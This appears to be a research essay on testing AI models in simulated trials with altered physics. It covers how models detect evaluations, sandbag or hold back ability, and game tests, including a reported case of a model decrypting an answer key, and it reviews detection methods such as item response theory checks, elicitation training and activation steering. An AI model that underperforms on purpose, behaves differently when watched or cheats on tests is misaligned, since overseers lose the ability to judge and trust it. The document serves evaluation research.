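The AI researcher Nate Soares argues that a capable AI could tell a simulation from reality. His argument appears in If Anyone Builds It's *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He is replying to a proposal for keeping AIs well behaved. Developers would train an AI in a small simulation, move it to a larger one and repeat this several times. Under the proposal, an AI that reached the real world would still suspect it was in a simulation and would behave in case someone was watching.

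Soares expects a capable AI to notice three differences:

- Reality is large and detailed enough to explain where the AI came from. It contains the people who built the AI and far more computing power than the AI needs to run.
- Reality responds in ways that are too costly to fake. If a superintelligent AI made a clever trade on the stock market, a billion trades by intelligent people might follow within a day.
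- The laws of reality are simple and make up a whole world, while a simulation looks more like a video game with an AI added to it.

The falling room fails on all three counts. Nothing in it could have produced an AI, it contains no crowd of intelligent people to react, and its odd law of falling looks like a designer's choice. Soares's conclusion therefore applies easily to this trial, but it doesn't invalidate the trial, which doesn't depend on deceiving the AI. The AI has to work out how the balls fall, which it can do even if it knows they are simulated.

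The argument is weaker as a claim about all tests, because it concerns a superintelligence that is free to look around. An AI answering a single request sees only a few lines of text, so the size of the real world doesn't help it much. Given a test record and a real one, even Opus 4.6, with its AUROC of 0.89, would rank them wrongly about one time in nine. But the argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use behaviour in a simulation to predict behaviour outside it, because an AI that can tell the two apart can behave well in one and differently in the other.

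### Measuring ability and predicting conduct

A test can measure an AI's ability even when the AI knows it is being tested, provided it tries, just as an exam measures what students can do. Announcing the test can also help, because an AI that knows what the tester wants is less likely to fail by misreading a vague request.

Predicting conduct is harder. Suppose the tester leaves the scoring file open in the falling room to see whether the AI would tamper with results in a real laboratory. An AI that suspects a test may leave the file alone because it expects someone to check, or change it because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. Neither choice reliably predicts what it would do in the laboratory.

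Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested matters more in tests of conduct than in tests of ability. Heidari and colleagues report that *Decomposing and Measuring Evaluation Awareness* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found models to be more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on the alignment of one of Anthropic's models because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

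Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a model can defeat any measurement of its behaviour, however good the judge, if it treats test-like questions differently. He trained two small models on harmful advice and measured how their behaviour shifted on a set of questions. It shifted as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others. This is mildly reassuring, although Kaplan doesn't rule out that awareness of being tested had an effect.

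Awareness of being tested can also distort a measure of ability by raising the score. Heidari and colleagues cite a report by Coleman on Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at 1,266 web research problems. In two cases, after an honest search had failed, the model concluded that it was being tested, identified the test and decrypted the answer key. It tried this 16 more times without success. An AI that recognises a physics trial might similarly look for published copies of the simulated world's laws, or for a way to exploit the simulator.

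### What a pass and a failure are worth

The effect of holding back is easiest to see in odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI able to discover altered laws passes a trial 80% of the time when it tries, and an AI without this ability passes 2% of the time. A result changes the odds that the AI is able by the following factors:

- After a pass: 0.80 / 0.02 = 40
- After a failure: 0.20 / 0.98 ≈ 0.20

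Now suppose that an able AI holds back half the time and always fails when it does. Its pass rate falls to 40% and its failure rate rises to 60%:

- After a pass: 0.40 / 0.02 = 20
- After a failure: 0.60 / 0.98 ≈ 0.61

If the tester starts with even odds, the probability that the AI is able becomes:

| Result | Able AI always tries | Able AI holds back half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 98% | 95% |
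| One failure | 17% | 38% |

The pass remains strong evidence, because an AI can't succeed by holding back. The failure loses most of its force.

Repeating a failed trial may give the tester little more evidence about whether an AI has the ability being tested. Consider a tester who starts with a 50% probability that the AI is able. If an able AI always tries, five failures in a row reduce that probability to about 0.04%. If an able AI decides afresh in each run whether to hold back, they reduce it to 8%. But if half of all able AIs hold back in every run, the probability is still 36% after five failures, compared with 38% after one. An AI with a lasting reason to hide its ability would probably hold back in every run.

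Awareness can also make a pass weaker evidence of ability. If recognising the test lets an AI that lacks the ability find a shortcut, and its pass rate rises from 2% to 10%, the factor for a pass drops from 40 to 8, assuming an able AI always tries. Checking passes for shortcuts protects against this. The remedies below are meant to restore the value of a failure as evidence.

### Giving the AI a reason to do well

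The easiest remedy is to remove any reason for the AI to fail on purpose. *Propensities Please* tells the model that a high score will have bad consequences for it. A tester can instead make sure that a good result in the falling room won't lead to restrictions or retraining, and tell the AI so.

This assumes that the AI believes the tester and cares about the consequences. The promise also has to be true. If developers restrict a model after such a promise, later models may learn about it from their training data. An outside tester may not be able to promise anything, since the developer decides what happens to the model.

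The tester can check whether the stakes affect performance by randomly assigning different real consequences to different copies of the AI. If the copies with nothing to lose do better, the other copies' scores understate the AI's ability. Equal scores are reassuring only to the extent that the AI believed what it was told about the consequences.

### Failures that don't fit the difficulty

An AI that holds back on some tasks may fail easy ones while passing hard ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, measures how unlikely such a pattern is. It gives the chance of passing a task as:

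P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the AI's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability around that difficulty. Suppose an easy room has a difficulty of −2, a hard room has a difficulty of 2, and a is 1 for both. Passing only the easy room is then e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as passing only the hard one. This ratio is the same whatever the AI's ability, so a lack of ability can't explain why an AI would pass only the hard room.

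*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of check on requests for harmful help. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, the instruction to be cautious applied only to certain requests. The check caught at least 80% of these selective changes, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. An AI that does worse on everything looks like a weaker AI, so detecting that requires an earlier estimate of its ability. Because the experiment made models more cautious rather than less able, it is only indirect evidence about hidden ability.

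Even if the check worked equally well in physics trials, most of its flags could be false. If one AI in 100 held back selectively, then among 1,000 AIs the check would flag about 8 of the 10 that held back and about 99 of the 990 honest ones. Only 7% of the flagged AIs would be holding back. Odd patterns have other causes too. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found them in ordinary medical exam results at every level of accuracy, often because a weak model had got very hard questions right. Faulty code can also make an able AI fail an easy task, as happened in DiscoverPhysics. A flag is therefore a reason to read the transcript, which may show a bug or a lucky guess.

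Another check, borrowed from clinical psychology, is to look for scores worse than chance. Someone guessing on 100 two-option questions should get about 50 right, and would get 35 or fewer only about once in 570 attempts. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* looked for such scores in small language models told to underperform, but the models mostly favoured certain answer positions instead. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), cautions that checks on response patterns might not work against a more sophisticated model.

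Unfamiliar physics makes this check less reliable, because the check assumes an AI will guess when it doesn't know the answer, and these trials deliberately make familiar beliefs misleading. In the falling room, an AI that wrongly believes heavy objects fall faster would answer every question about which ball lands first incorrectly, even if it were trying its best.

### Further training to draw out ability

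Training can draw out ability that an AI isn't showing. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this in a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and the other had to identify those models. The second team misjudged most of the five when it could only study their outputs and internal signals, and again when it could also train them. But training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every underperforming model.

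The same training sometimes improved the honest models, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was holding back. This may not matter much for measuring ability, since the tester mainly wants to know what the AI can do. Suppose that after one demonstration every able AI passes 80% of the time, while the pass rate of an unable AI rises from 2% to 10%. A failure then multiplies the earlier odds that the AI is able by 0.20 / 0.90, or 0.22, which makes it almost as strong as evidence as if no AI ever held back. However, the factor for a pass falls to 8.

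Choosing a demonstration is harder for an unfamiliar-physics trial than for an ordinary test. A demonstration from the falling room would reveal that room's altered law. One from a very different task might have no effect, because Taylor and colleagues found that training on other tasks failed to remove the underperformance. A reasonable compromise is a demonstration from the same kind of room with a different altered law. The tester should also give the same training to a model known to be weak, to see how much of the improvement comes from learning the method.

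The remedy depends on deliberate underperformance being as easy to remove from real systems as it was in the game. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may not be, since their models had learned a simple conditional habit and had no goal of their own to protect. Their tasks also had clear correct answers, unlike open-ended exploration.

### Examining internal signals

An AI's internal signals might reveal both whether it knows it is being tested and what it intends, because they don't depend on what it chooses to say. In Taylor and colleagues' game, signals associated with deception did better than studying outputs, but they raised false alarms and the investigators found them hard to trust. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such methods work differently from model to model and carry over poorly from one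 kind of deception to another. These methods also require access to a model's activations, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have.

A signal of test awareness in the falling room would reveal little about whether an AI is trying to do well, because an able AI should recognise the simulation either way. Weakening the signal and seeing whether the score rises would be more informative. Kaplan describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

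This adjustment could backfire in a test of unfamiliar physics. The AI correctly believes that it is in a simulation, and that belief may be what leads it to question the textbook law. If the adjustment makes the AI treat the room as real, it may also make it trust ordinary physics and put both balls at the same height. The tester then couldn't tell from a lower score whether the AI had been trying before. The tester should make the same adjustment in the normal control, where believing in ordinary physics does no harm, and compare the two changes in score. Strong adjustments can also damage a model, as when one model that Heidari and colleagues tested began to return empty answers.
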